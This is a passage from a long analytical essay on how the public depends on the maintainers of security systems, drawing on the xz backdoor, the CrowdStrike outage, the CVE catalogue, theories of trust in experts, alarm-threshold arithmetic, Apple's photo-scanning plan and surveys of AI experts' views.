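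xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. It isn't a protective technology itself, but some versions of Linux loaded part of it into the program that controls remote logins. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 he told users that he had long-term mental health problems, while several accounts complained about his slow progress and pressed him to accept help. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful work since 2021, and Collin gradually made this person a maintainer with control over releases.

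In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions containing a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March after noticing remote logins took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Investigators suspect some of the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, though nobody has publicly established who ran it.

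Emerson's equation explains how the newcomer gained power over Collin, who badly needed help and was getting little from anyone else. Anyone counting maintainers would have seen the number go from one to two and thought the project safer. The truck factor doesn't account for whether a new maintainer can be trusted, since it measures only protection against people leaving.

A similar handover had already gone wrong in 2018. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes how Dominic Tarr handed a popular module over to a stranger, who used it to attack other people's software. Tarr explained that the stranger had emailed him and asked to maintain it. One user told Tarr that he had put millions of people at risk and was responsible for the package because he had made it public. Tarr had provided the module for free, and the people blaming him had not offered to maintain it.

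### CrowdStrike and the CVE catalogue

CrowdStrike, by contrast, had thousands of employees. It sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and updates the software often to detect new methods. On 19 July 2024, one update made the software try to read a twenty-first item from a list of twenty. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

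CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff around the world still had to repair many machines by hand. Baldoni and Di Luna (2025), in *Sovereignty in the digital era*, report that the fault affected more than 8 million computers and disrupted banks, airports and shops for several days. CrowdStrike can update its customers' computers within minutes to respond to a new threat, so the faulty update could disable them just as quickly. Customers could have bought a rival's product the year before, but no rival could restart their machines once the update had disabled them.

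Baldoni and Di Luna recommend using a wider range of suppliers. If a country's hospitals were spread evenly over four security products, one bad update would stop only about a quarter of them. But each hospital would still depend on one supplier, and the four products might share a weakness that makes them all fail at once.

A protective technology can also depend on a single source of money, even when it has plenty of skilled people. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. A software company, a hospital and a government agency can then tell that they are discussing the same flaw. More than 400 organisations can assign these numbers, but MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the central system with money from the US government.

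On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended it at the last moment by 11 months, to March 2026. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation meant to end the catalogue's reliance on one government, and in May the European Union opened its own vulnerability database. In September 2025 CISA said it wanted to keep leading the catalogue and would look at other sources of funding.

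In Emerson's terms, Europe was making itself less dependent by building an alternative. But the catalogue is useful largely because everyone uses the same numbers. If rival databases numbered flaws differently, governments would be more independent, but the hospital would find it harder to work out which patch it needed. The best arrangement is probably several funders for one shared list, though they would have to agree on who runs it.

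### What maintainers need from the people they protect

Maintainers also depend on the people they protect. Emerson's second equation reverses the first: the power of the protected over the maintainers equals how much the maintainers need from them that they cannot get elsewhere. Paying customers have some power over a company because they can leave. A volunteer may want nothing from users except courtesy, so users have very little power over the work, though they have many ways to make the volunteer's life unpleasant.

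In a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays some of them to meet security standards, 60 per cent were unpaid, and the same share had quit a project or thought about quitting. Since then, AI tools that find flaws have added to the reports maintainers have to read.

Pressure can also come from strangers. Bressers wrote his post after *The Register* reported that the US Defense Department relied on a tool by a lone Russian developer, who was then attacked online. Bressers argued that the developer's nationality was irrelevant, and that the real risk was a maintainer who is "grossly underpaid and overworked". He is right that nationality is a poor guide, since attackers can lie about theirs. But location has some relevance, because a government can threaten a maintainer who lives within its reach.

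Some of these maintainers receive money, but often not those on whom most others depend. Tsakpinis and colleagues compared their 730 packages with those that existing schemes support. The owners of 20,433 Python packages had received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors, which lets users donate to developers. Raising all of these packages to the top maintenance score would have achieved only about 28 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 80 per cent for the 730. Only a third of the 730 had a donation link.

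Paying the right people may not be enough either. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that donations do not consistently lead to more development work, which isn't surprising if the money is too little for anyone to leave their job. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, instead uses public money to commission specific maintenance work on open-source software. This is a better way to pay for dull but necessary tasks, but it leaves the work vulnerable to a government's budget decisions, as the CVE catalogue was.

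The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, places legal duties on "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must adopt a security policy and cooperate with regulators. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it helps develop the software. Regulators cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules, and individual volunteers do not count as stewards.

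The Act requires more of companies that sell digital products. They must check the open-source components they use, report any flaws they find to the maintainers and share any fixes they write, but they do not have to pay the maintainers. The companies' duty to report exploited flaws to the authorities applied from 11 September 2026, while the article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027. Shared fixes could save volunteers a good deal of work, but companies that send only reports will add to it.

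Emerson identified four ways to make an unequal relationship more balanced. The weaker side can care less about what it receives or find it elsewhere, or the stronger side can come to want more from the weaker or lose its other sources of what it wants. People can't easily care less about their safety, and alternatives are slow to build. Paying maintainers makes them want more from their users, because they then have something to lose if they neglect them. Emerson linked the fourth way, removing the stronger side's other sources, to coalitions, so companies that rely on OpenSSL might bargain with its team as a single customer. That could work with a team that sells support contracts, but unpaid volunteers can respond to more pressure by quitting.

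## Why the protected find it hard to judge their protectors

The third premise is that the protected cannot judge how well maintainers do their work. Few members of a parish could assess OpenSSL's source code, but people also trust doctors and pilots whose work they can't check. The premise is worrying only if the protected lack even the indirect evidence that makes it reasonable to trust other experts.

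### Reasons at second hand

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such a belief can still be rational if the person has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The person's reasons are facts about the expert, such as her training and research, and are not themselves evidence about smoking.

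Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. Asking questions exposes only the more obvious quacks, and asking a second expert about the first means relying on the second. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He noted that these suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly.

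Experts are also laypeople about much of what they rely on. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in it. Kehrer and Gaynor are in a similar position, because their library uses ciphers from OpenSSL and runs on processors that other people designed.

People can reasonably trust maintainers whose work they can't assess if they have good reasons to think the maintainers are competent and honest. Patients can trust a doctor partly because other doctors might notice the doctor's mistakes. But when a software library has two maintainers, few people know the code well enough to notice the maintainers' mistakes.

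### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists study a similar problem in credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can't tell the quality of a credence good even after using it, whereas they can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observed that customers still worry after paying for a repair, because the mechanic may have charged for work that he didn't do or that the car didn't need.

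Protection against rare attacks is especially hard to judge. The owner of a badly repaired car may at least find that it breaks down again, but a company with weak encryption may notice nothing until someone exploits it. A company that pays for more protection than it needs may never find out.

Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, found that making a seller's advice easier to check helps customers only up to a point. In his model, an expert sets prices and recommends a treatment, and the customer can pay to verify the recommendation. Customers gain nothing if verification is too expensive to use, because they wastefully reject some recommendations. They also gain nothing if it is free, because the expert then captures the whole benefit through the price. They do best when the cost is somewhere in between. The result for free verification depends on the expert setting the price, so it is more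 relevant to a company like CrowdStrike than to volunteers who charge nothing.

Liability may protect buyers better than verification does. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and a co-author, reports a laboratory market in which making sellers liable for inadequate treatment greatly improved results. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received had little effect, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Volunteer maintainers usually offer their software without any warranty, so their users lack the safeguard that worked best in the experiment.

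### Five kinds of evidence

Hardwig had described laypeople's trust in experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence, signs of bias, and their track records.

A layperson who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves many unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a polished speaker can create the same impression. Users can apply this test to the dispute over OpenSSL, because Kehrer and Gaynor published their criticisms and anyone can see whether OpenSSL's team replies. But much security work produces no public debate, partly because maintainers often have good reason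 to keep a flaw secret until they fix it.

Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound updates and 30 per cent of faulty ones. An approval is then three times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one, so it raises a user's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. A second approval, from an equally good reviewer who checks the update independently, raises it to 90 per cent. But if the second reviewer approves whatever the first one does, confidence stays at 75 per cent, and adding more reviewers like that would not change it. According to Goldman, even a reviewer who doesn't always copy the first adds nothing if they are as likely to follow the first into a mistake as into a correct judgement.

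Coady (2006) replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide some evidence if they choose their leader carefully. A bank that compares several libraries before adopting OpenSSL gives other users a reason to trust it, even if the bank never reads the code, but a bank that just copies everyone else gives them hardly any. Users rarely know how a bank made its choice, so OpenSSL's popularity was weak evidence that anyone had checked it.

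Appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials, have a similar weakness. Lasse Collin knew xz better than anyone, but he was wrong to trust Jia Tan. Users could have hired an auditor, but then they would have had to judge the auditor.

Bias is easier for an outsider to detect. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Anyone can similarly see that a security company profits when customers fear attacks. Outsiders can use such evidence fairly well to judge companies that sell protection, but it doesn't show how skilled anyone is. Steve Henson and his colleagues appeared to act in good faith, and Heartbleed still got into OpenSSL. Outsiders also can't use this evidence to judge someone like Jia Tan, whose real interests nobody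 knew.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five. In his example, only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Likewise, a driver who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car starts after the repair. Users can rarely check security work this way. They can see some failures, but a day without a breach looks the same whether the protection worked or nobody attacked.

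### Ten quiet years

A simple calculation shows how little people learn from an absence of disasters. Suppose good protection leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and poor protection leaves a 1 per cent chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

- 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990 with good protection
- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 with poor protection.

Someone who starts out thinking that good and poor protection are equally likely should then put the probability of good protection at

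0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904) ≈ 0.52

Ten quiet years have therefore raised this person's confidence from 50 to 52 per cent, even though poor protection is ten times as dangerous as good protection. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 325 quiet years. A catastrophe in the first year would lower their confidence from 50 to about 9 per cent, but only after the harm had happened.

People can learn much faster from minor failures. Suppose good protection allows an average of one minor incident a year and poor protection allows three, and the incidents occur independently. A year with one incident would raise the same person's confidence that the protection is good from 50 to about 71 per cent. This works only if the minor incidents have the same causes as catastrophes and somebody reports them honestly. Counts of published flaws are harder to interpret, because a team that searches thoroughly for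 flaws may publish more of them than a careless one.

### The year-2000 problem

The calculation assumed that everyone knew how serious the threat was. In practice, a quiet year may also mean that there was never much danger. People argued about this after 1 January 2000, when computers around the world kept working.

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairing them ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Most of the failures that occurred were minor. One of the more serious was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a date error led to wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Staff did not discover the error until May.

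The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had coordinated the American effort, concluded in its final report that the threat had been real and the work worthwhile. Countries that had done much less also had few problems, which the council attributed partly to their lighter reliance on computers and to what they had learned from countries that started earlier. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most systems it would have been far cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed, and that officials had little reason to say so because they would take the blame if something went wrong.

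The less prepared countries are better evidence than the quiet New Year itself, because they show what happened where people did less. But those countries also benefited from work done elsewhere, since they used many of the same commercial programs, which the manufacturers had already repaired. Both conclusions may therefore be partly right, because the repairs to widely used software could have been essential even if much of the local checking was a waste of money. More than two decades later, a layperson still has no easy way to tell how much of the spending was necessary.

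### What the source code leaves out

If the protected can learn so little from results, they might do better to have someone inspect the protection itself. Open-source software lets anyone read the source code that programmers write, but computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a program can differ from its source code. Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, described a compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to that copy. He could then delete them from the compiler's source code, because the compiler already in use would add them to each new copy. Someone could read all the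 source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have tampered with other programs, or even with the low-level instructions inside a processor, where the change would be almost impossible to detect. Hardly anyone can follow this advice, because it would mean writing all of their own software and building their own hardware. More practically, the lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

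### Checks that do not rely on the maintainer

Programmers have since found ways to check some of what Thompson thought people had to take on trust. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets identical machine code. Several organisations that don't trust each other can each compile a program and publish a short fingerprint of the result. If the fingerprints match, the maintainer did not secretly change the program after publishing the source. This is the independent agreement Goldman's test requires, and a layperson can compare the fingerprints.

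But a reproducible build repeats any fault in the source, and everyone who uses the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised result. Part of the xz backdoor was in the package of files that Jia Tan released but not in the public record of the source code. People who built xz from that package could have got identical results that all contained the backdoor. To notice the difference, they would also have had to compare the package with the public record.

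Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, is a way to check a compiler for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from somewhere else, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden alterations, and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the two will differ, unless the second compiler contains them too. The tester still has to trust that it doesn't, and that the source code has no flaws of its own.

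Formal proofs can rule out many of those flaws. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, checked by computer, that a program does what a precise description says it should. In 2009 a team in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The original proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions. A proof that OpenSSL never read beyond the data it had received would have ruled out Heartbleed, but it would not have shown that the developers had chosen the right ciphers or foreseen every kind of attack. People also have to trust that the description covers everything they need, and few of the protected could judge whether it does.

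Buterin made the optimistic case in a September 2025 essay on openness and verifiability. He wants both at every level of the technology people depend on, from applications down to chips, so that users don't have to take a manufacturer's word for what a device does. He also wants them in medicine, where he thinks the secrecy around Covid vaccines contributed to public distrust.

The technical checks support part of his case. They let thousands of outside specialists test claims that once only the maintainers could confirm, so a dishonest maintainer is more likely to be exposed. But somebody has to do the checking, and nobody caught Heartbleed in OpenSSL's open code for two years. With openness, the protected trust that some independent specialist is checking the maintainers' work instead of trusting the maintainers themselves, which is safer only if someone is actually checking.

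### Judging institutions instead

One objection to the premise is that laypeople don't need to judge maintainers or their code, because they can judge institutions by their records, as passengers do with airlines. Goldman supports this idea, since once experts have proved themselves through results anyone can see, they can train others and vouch for them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether judging experts in such ways reliably leads novices to better-justified conclusions.

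The objection works where results are frequent and hard to hide, and where someone other than the maintainer records them. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, the public hears about crashes, and in many countries an independent body investigates them. The objection also works where people can compare results with and without the protection. In the main 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 162 people given a placebo fell ill with Covid, compared with 8 given the vaccine, in groups of about the same size. A layperson still has to trust those who ran the trial and the regulators who checked it, but doesn't need to know immunology to see the difference. The third premise is therefore largely false for vaccines with good trials.

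It is much closer to the truth for protection against rare attacks, where nobody can run such a trial and even the maintainers may not know about a failure. Governments have the same problem. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, observed that policy makers increasingly rely on experts for decisions involving serious public risks, so voters who judge a government's record may be judging another group of laypeople.

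The public can judge some parts of an institution's work. Users can look up how long a project took to repair a reported flaw, or whether a company tests an update on a few machines before sending it to all of them. CrowdStrike's customers learned a good deal about its testing in July 2024, when a faulty update crashed many of their computers. But in March 2014, a user who looked up how quickly OpenSSL had repaired its known flaws would have learned nothing about Heartbleed, which was still undisclosed.

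## How technical priorities differ from the values of the protected

The argument's fourth premise is that maintainers have different priorities from the people they protect. This can happen for several reasons, each calling for a different remedy. Suppose a hospital's security team makes every computer lock after a minute without use. The team may value patients' privacy more, and speed less, than the nurses do. Or it may share the nurses' values but never have watched one of them type a password during an emergency, in which case a day on the ward might correct its view. Or it may understand the problem but keep the setting because the hospital counts data breaches but not the minutes nurses lose. The hospital could then change what it measures.

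A real difference in values is harder to deal with because it can remain even when everyone has the same information and good incentives. It is also easy to miss because it may be built into a setting that looks purely technical, such as how much evidence a system needs before it raises an alarm.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements even in the most technical part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought people should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

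Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study when setting dioxin limits. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the last count settled it by voting because they could not readily agree.

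If a pathologist classes every doubtful growth in rat livers as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be, which could lead to weak rules and more illness. Classing them all as cancerous may burden industry with needless costs. No one can determine which mistake is worse from knowledge of rat livers alone.

Some philosophers replied that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires a judgement about evidence. His answer is not entirely convincing, since a scientist can also report how uncertain the estimate is. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

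The reply works less well for maintainers, because a protective system often has to act before anyone can consult the people it covers. A virus scanner either blocks a file or lets it run. Whoever set its threshold has already decided how many harmless files it may block to stop a dangerous one.

### The alarm rule

The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C_FP the cost of acting on a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a real threat (a false negative). For simplicity, correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake if the threat isn't real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

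p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose two communities share an alarm that closes all public gatherings when a dangerous disease may be spreading. The first has many elderly members and rates the harm of a needless closure at 1 and of a missed outbreak at 9, so it wants gatherings closed when the probability of an outbreak is above 10 per cent. The second believes it has a duty to worship together and rates both harms at 1, so it wants them closed only above 50 per cent. The second community may fear an outbreak as much as the first does and mind closures nine times as much, since ratings of 9 and 9 would give the same threshold.

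If the probability is 30 per cent, the first community's expected loss is 0.7 from closing and 2.7 from staying open. The second's is 0.7 from closing and 0.3 from staying open. Closing is therefore better for the first community and staying open is better for the second, so no shared setting suits both, even if they agree about the evidence.

A maintainer might try to be fair by adding up the two communities' losses. With the original figures, the combined loss is 2 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed outbreak, so the joint threshold is about 17 per cent and the gatherings close. But if the second community's loss is 9 for either error, the totals become 10 and 18, the threshold rises to about 36 per cent, and the gatherings stay open. The decision depends on how one community's losses compare with the other's, which cannot be determined by measuring the disease.

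More accurate tests can make the conflict rarer. The two communities agree when the probability is below 10 per cent or above 50 per cent, and a better test would put it in one of those ranges more often. Douglas points out that larger studies reduce both kinds of error but are expensive. A two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

The same formula shows how incentives can distort a maintainer's choice. Suppose a security company loses 9 in future business when it misses an attack but only 0.1 when a false alarm stops its customers from working. The best threshold for the company is 0.1/9.1, or about 1 per cent. It would interrupt customers over threats that even the more fearful community, with its threshold of 10 per cent, would prefer to ignore. The company's engineers may share their customers' values and still choose this setting, because false alarms mostly harm other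 people.

### What surveys of technical people show

Maintainers could have different values from the public, but surveys are needed to show whether technical people do. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. They received 691 responses and analysed those from US citizens and residents. Sixty per cent wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes but not to regulate business tightly. Only about 35 per cent of the public chose that combination, among both Democrats and Republicans.

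The researchers also tested whether the founders were merely defending their own industry by asking some of them about Uber's practice of raising fares when demand is high, and others about florists who raise prices on holidays. Ninety-three per cent of the founders asked about Uber called its practice fair, compared with 43 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans. Ninety-six per cent of those asked about florists called the higher prices fair, while most Democrats and Republicans called them unfair. Technology founders don't profit from flower sales, so this looks like a real difference in values. Computer science students at Stanford already held many of the same views, but biology students did not.

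Founders are not the same as maintainers, though. Many probably never work on their company's code, while Kehrer and Gaynor maintain a major library in their spare time. The survey is more relevant to a company like CrowdStrike, where executives can decide what the maintainers work on.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts surveyed in 2024. Pew found the experts through lists of speakers and authors at AI conferences.

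| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

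Experts and the public differ most in what they expect to happen, and people who want the same future can disagree about whether AI will bring it. The experts may know more, but they may also have more to gain, since 76 per cent expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. The gap on job losses could also come from different values or from experts feeling secure in their own jobs.

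O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) expected AI researchers to think very differently from the public and were surprised by how much the two groups agreed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* compares responses from 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 with earlier surveys in the UK. It found that 87 per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Two-thirds of the researchers also thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects.

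The evidence conflicts on whether AI practitioners and researchers are more willing than the public to let companies train AI on other people's work without permission. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 31 per cent of AI practitioners would allow training on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, 47 per cent of academic researchers and 43 per cent of those in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission, compared with 37 per cent of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", and without those answers the public figure is about 49 per cent, close to that for researchers.

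The larger survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, is probably the better guide to what researchers think. Loakman and Lin had only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, whom they recruited partly through social media and their university's email lists. But only about 5 per cent of the researchers O'Donovan's team contacted completed the larger survey, and those who did may have cared more than most about AI's effects on society.

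Experts also differ among themselves. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36 per cent of female experts did. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. A protective system's priorities could therefore depend on which experts maintain it. Most maintainers of cryptographic libraries or disease monitoring networks are not AI researchers, so these surveys are only indirect evidence about them. The surveys suggest that technical people worry about many of the same harms as everyone else but tend to expect more good from technology.

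### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check American customers' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. US law requires companies to report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020 Apple sent 265 reports and Facebook sent more than 20 million. The comparison made Apple look negligent, though the numbers partly reflected how hard each company had searched.

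Apple wanted to find images of child sexual abuse without looking through everyone's photos. Each iPhone would carry an encrypted list of fingerprints, short codes calculated from images that child-safety groups had already identified. When a customer uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone would compare the photo's fingerprint with the list and attach an encrypted result. Apple could read the results only once an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching pictures and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it.

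Apple said this threshold would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. If that was right, a billion accounts would produce at most about one such mistake every thousand years. But someone with 20 known images would not be flagged. Apple had weighed false accusations against missed offenders for all its customers, much as the alarm rule requires.

Many security researchers opposed the plan for reasons other than the threshold. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton had built a similar system and warned in *The Washington Post* that it was dangerous. A government could make Apple use a different list, perhaps of political images, and users would have no way of knowing. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety groups in at least two countries. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders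 had also used a version of the software already on iPhones to find two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such cases.

That October, 14 specialists argued in the paper *Bugs in our Pockets* that scanning on people's own devices would endanger everyone's privacy and security without reliably preventing crime. They included Schneier, who had written about Heartbleed, and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of MIT's 1977 cipher. Apple had already postponed its scanning plan in September, and it abandoned the plan in December 2022. In 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, told a child-safety group, much as the specialists had argued, that scanning would give data thieves new ways in and could lead to broader surveillance.

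Technicians cared about values, and some of the most skilled were among the strongest defenders of users' liberty. Others supported the plan, which Apple's engineers had designed. Apple published favourable assessments by academics, including the cryptographer Mihir Bellare. Reuters reported that Apple employees had posted more than 800 messages about the plan on an internal channel, many expressing worry about government misuse. It added that the company's core security staff did not seem to be the main critics. People with similar training evidently reached different conclusions, and those outside Apple were freer to state theirs in public.

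Another part of the announcement looks more like the result of a narrower view. Apple planned to warn children when they sent or received nude pictures in its Messages app, and to let parents of children under 13 receive an alert if the child viewed or sent the picture anyway. Civil liberties groups pointed out that an alert could endanger a gay or transgender child with hostile parents. Apple presumably wanted to keep those children safe too, and it removed the alerts before releasing the feature.

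### When the protected disagree

The Apple case also raises the objection to the fourth premise that maintainers can't depart from the values of the protected if the protected have no common values. An official at the national centre that collects abuse reports dismissed the plan's critics as "the screeching voices of the minority", while more than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon it. In 2024 a woman whose relative had abused her as a child and shared pictures of the abuse sued Apple for dropping the system. Apple's choice affected both her and the customers who feared surveillance.

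The American public is similarly divided about AI. McClain and colleagues found that 64 per cent of Democrats worried more about too little regulation than too much, as did 55 per cent of Republicans. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought policy debates about AI should focus 57 per cent on science and 42 per cent on the public's values. It would be hard to divide a debate about an alarm threshold this way, and the proposal that citizens choose ends and experts choose means has the same problem.

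The objection is right that maintainers haven't betrayed "the public's values" just because many people dislike a decision. Any setting would disappoint somebody when one community wants to act above 10 per cent and another only above 50. But this disagreement gives maintainers more power, because there is no single threshold that everyone wants for them to find. Even perfectly informed and unselfish maintainers have to decide whose values the system will follow. The premise should therefore be that maintainers' priorities differ from those of at least some of the people they protect, which is almost certain to be true of any shared protection in a pluralist society.

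Maintainers can sometimes avoid the choice by letting people adjust their own protection. When Apple gave up scanning, it announced optional encryption that prevents even Apple from reading a customer's stored photos. Customers who fear surveillance can turn it on and others can leave it off, but children shown in abuse images have no say over the settings on the phones that hold them.

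## Whether the protected can leave or replace the maintainers

The fifth premise is that the protected cannot leave or replace their maintainers. After Heartbleed, Google left OpenSSL for its own fork and the Fort Worth diocese did not, although both had the same legal right to copy the code.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of such choices. When an organisation's work gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railways could keep running without them because public money covered the losses. Similarly, Google's engineers could judge OpenSSL better than almost any other user, but they had less reason to press for improvements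 once they had their own version.

### What it costs to leave

An open-source licence gives everyone a formal right to fork a project, but the right is useful only to people who would lose more by staying than they would spend on running their own version. Suppose a safe fork of a security library needs three engineers and costs $600,000 a year. A bank that loses $1 million a year through the maintainers' decisions should fork the library, while a parish that loses $2,000 should stay. Five hundred such parishes together also lose $1 million a year, so they would all gain by sharing a fork at $1,200 each, but each would gain more if the other 499 paid for it.

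The same figures show how a right to fork can protect people who never use it. Maintainers who want the bank to stay cannot cost it more than $600,000 a year, and the parishes benefit from that limit whenever they want the same things as the bank. The limit does not help them when they want something different, such as support for old computers that the bank has already thrown away.

A working fork needs developers as well as money. The Ethereum Foundation's *Decentralized Protocol Monetization and Forks* (2014) considered why a digital currency might keep its value when anyone can copy and improve its code. Its first answer was that every project has a core development team. Someone who copies the code doesn't get the team with it. According to The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers*, the entire staff of the company that oversaw the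 development of Zcash, a digital currency designed for privacy, left in January 2026 after a dispute with the non-profit behind it. They said they would continue the same work in a new company, but the currency's price fell by 20 per cent in a day. This suggests that investors were worried about who would maintain it, though they may have been reacting to the quarrel itself.

### Protections that need everyone

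Leaving is harder when a protection is useful mainly because other people use it too. Suppose a common system is worth 10 to each user, and a better-run copy would be worth 12 if everyone moved to it. A user who moves alone gets only 2, so nobody wants to go first, even though everyone would gain from moving together. The shared numbering in the CVE catalogue of software flaws is an example.

People who leave a DNA screening system also endanger those who stay, so those who stay have good reason to stop them. A community that dislikes the screening rules cannot escape their effects by opting out. Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully leave a public good. For example, parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools.

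In these cases people can replace the maintainers only for everyone at once, which takes wide agreement. A pluralist society may agree that the maintainers are bad and still be unable to agree on new ones. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for protections that the threat forces communities to share, and weakest for software that a large organisation can run alone.

### Ethereum's split

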